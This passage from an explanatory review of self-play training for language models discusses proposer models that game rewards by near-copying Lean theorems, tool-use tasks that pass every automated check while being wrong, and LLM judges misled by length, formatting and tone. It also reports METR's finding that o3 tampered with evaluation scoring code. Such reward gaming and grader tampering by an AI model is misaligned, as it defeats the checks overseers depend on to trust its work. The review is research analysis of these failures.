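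By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible theorems were close copies of the originals. Under a difficulty reward, the figure had fallen below 1% by iteration 40. When the researchers standardised theorem and variable names at one checkpoint, 77.5% of the theorems trained under the cosine reward were identical to the originals. The copies passed Lean's checks because renaming doesn't affect whether a theorem is true or its proof is valid.

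The remedy was to multiply the cosine by $1 - J$, where $J$ is the number of distinct tokens the two theorems share divided by the number that appear in either. If each theorem has 20 distinct tokens and they differ in one, $J$ is 19/21 and the copy keeps about a tenth of its reward. With this factor, the share of close copies stayed below 0.5% from iteration 60 to 150.

| Proposer's reward | Extra targets proved, compared with the difficulty reward |
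|---|---|
| Cosine | +3.1 |
| Novelty alone | −7.9 |
| Cosine × novelty | +13.6 |

These are averages over checkpoints from iteration 15 to 115, with one run per method. Surprisingly, the proposer that mostly copied did no worse than the one trained on difficulty. Copying seems to have wasted opportunities more than it harmed the solver. Fixing the copying also gained only 13.6 theorems, or 0.4% of the targets.

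The combined reward matched the difficulty reward's final coverage in 93 iterations instead of 150, which saved 40% of the GPU-hours. But the saving is partly due to coverage growing so slowly that a lead of a few theorems can take many iterations to gain. By iteration 150, the two methods had proved 2,031 and 2,010 targets respectively, so the speed-up is a much less clear result than the copying.

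### Tasks that pass every check

*Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) applies self-play to tool use, where a model turns a request into a structured command for software. The proposer writes a request, a menu of available tools and the correct call. A program checks that the tool is on the menu, that the call includes every required field, and that each value in the call appears in the request. The proposer also earns a difficulty reward, which is highest when the solver succeeds in 25% to 75% of attempts.

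A flawed task can meet all of these criteria. Suppose the request is "I've moved my trip from Monday to Friday, so please book the train", and the stored call books a train for Monday. The tool exists, the fields are complete and "Monday" appears in the request. If the solver makes the same mistake in half its attempts, the task also receives the full difficulty reward.

Tool-R0 has two further safeguards against such tasks, but both rely on the solver. The solver rates how well each call fits its request on a scale from 1 to 5, and a task enters the training set only if the solver's answers agree with the stored call often enough. Late in training, the average rating was still only about 3. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that smaller models sometimes wrote tasks that passed the checks but provided poor supervision. They describe these cases as rare and expect them to diminish with stronger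 models, but do not say how many there were.

The method nevertheless improved Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from 24.9% to 47.8% on average over five tool-use benchmarks, slightly above the 46.1% it reached when trained on the best of four existing datasets. Without the difficulty reward, the model reached 43.5%, so the checks and the rest of the training loop produced most of the gain. In longer runs, smaller models usually peaked around the third of five rounds and then levelled off or declined slightly, while a 3B model was still improving.

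Difficulty was again an imperfect measure of usefulness. Acikgoz and colleagues suggest replacing it with a signal closer to learning progress, such as the solver's loss or gradients. *CompassPlay* uses a reward of this kind, but its proposer learned to copy.

### Models as judges

For essays or open-ended advice, where no program can check the answer, self-play usually uses another language model as the judge. Such a judge is external to the policy, but it can share the policy's weaknesses or have others that the policy learns to exploit. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested nine judges on 150 examples in which length, formatting or a confident tone could mislead them. They tested each judge with and without a rubric, a list of explicit criteria for the answer. The table gives the share of correct preferences for five of the judges, without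 and with the rubric.

| Judge | Length | Formatting | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.24 → 0.66 | 0.40 → 0.52 | 0.48 → 0.74 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.62 → 0.78 | 0.50 → 0.76 | 0.50 → 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.28 → 0.74 | 0.50 → 0.82 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.56 → 0.76 | 0.46 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.94 |
| RM-R1 (a reward model) | 0.58 → 0.78 | 0.34 → 0.50 | 0.50 → 0.66 |

If each example offers two answers, as preference tests usually do, guessing would score 0.50. Without a rubric, no judge averaged above 0.54 over the three biases. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.24 on length, so it preferred the worse answer about three times in four. Using it as a reward on examples like these would train a model to favour the worse answer.

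Rubrics helped every judge on every bias. With them, the judges' averages ranged from 0.64 to 0.84, and the two models built to supply rewards were near the bottom at 0.65. Each bias has only 50 examples, so each figure in the table has a standard error of up to 0.07. The examples also target known weaknesses, and judges should do better on ordinary answers. But a policy in training will soon stop producing ordinary answers if a particular style earns more reward.

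Capable models can also game graders that aren't language models. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model had tampered with the scoring code in some of METR's tests. This happened during evaluations, but a training reward that couldn't detect the cheating would have reinforced it.

### What grounding costs

The methods need very different amounts of labelled data. *CompassPlay*'s coding experiment used 32 worked solutions, SOAR needs hundreds of hard problems with known answers, and the larger version of R-Few uses about 11,600 examples. SPICE needs no labelled questions, though someone still has to choose accurate and relevant documents. In Lean, *CompassPlay* used the solver's own verified proofs instead of reference solutions from people, which meant the proposer could influence the reference.

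The other main drawback is computation. SOAR's nested training requires the most, but simpler rewards add to it too. *CompassPlay*'s gradients lengthened each coding step from 163 to 222 seconds. Even with the plain difficulty reward, computing the proposer's reward took 44% of each step's time, mostly because the solver had to attempt the new tasks. Tool-R0 similarly uses eight attempts per task to estimate difficulty.

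For some subjects, neither labels nor computation can provide a reliable check. Yu, Mou and colleagues surveyed existing work and found that self-play research is concentrated in areas where a program can verify the answer. Creative writing has no agreed standard that a program could apply. In scientific research, it may take many experiments to find out whether an idea was good, and by then it's hard to tell which earlier step deserved the reward. A rubric makes a judge more reliable in such areas, but someone has to write it, and it covers only the faults its author thought of.
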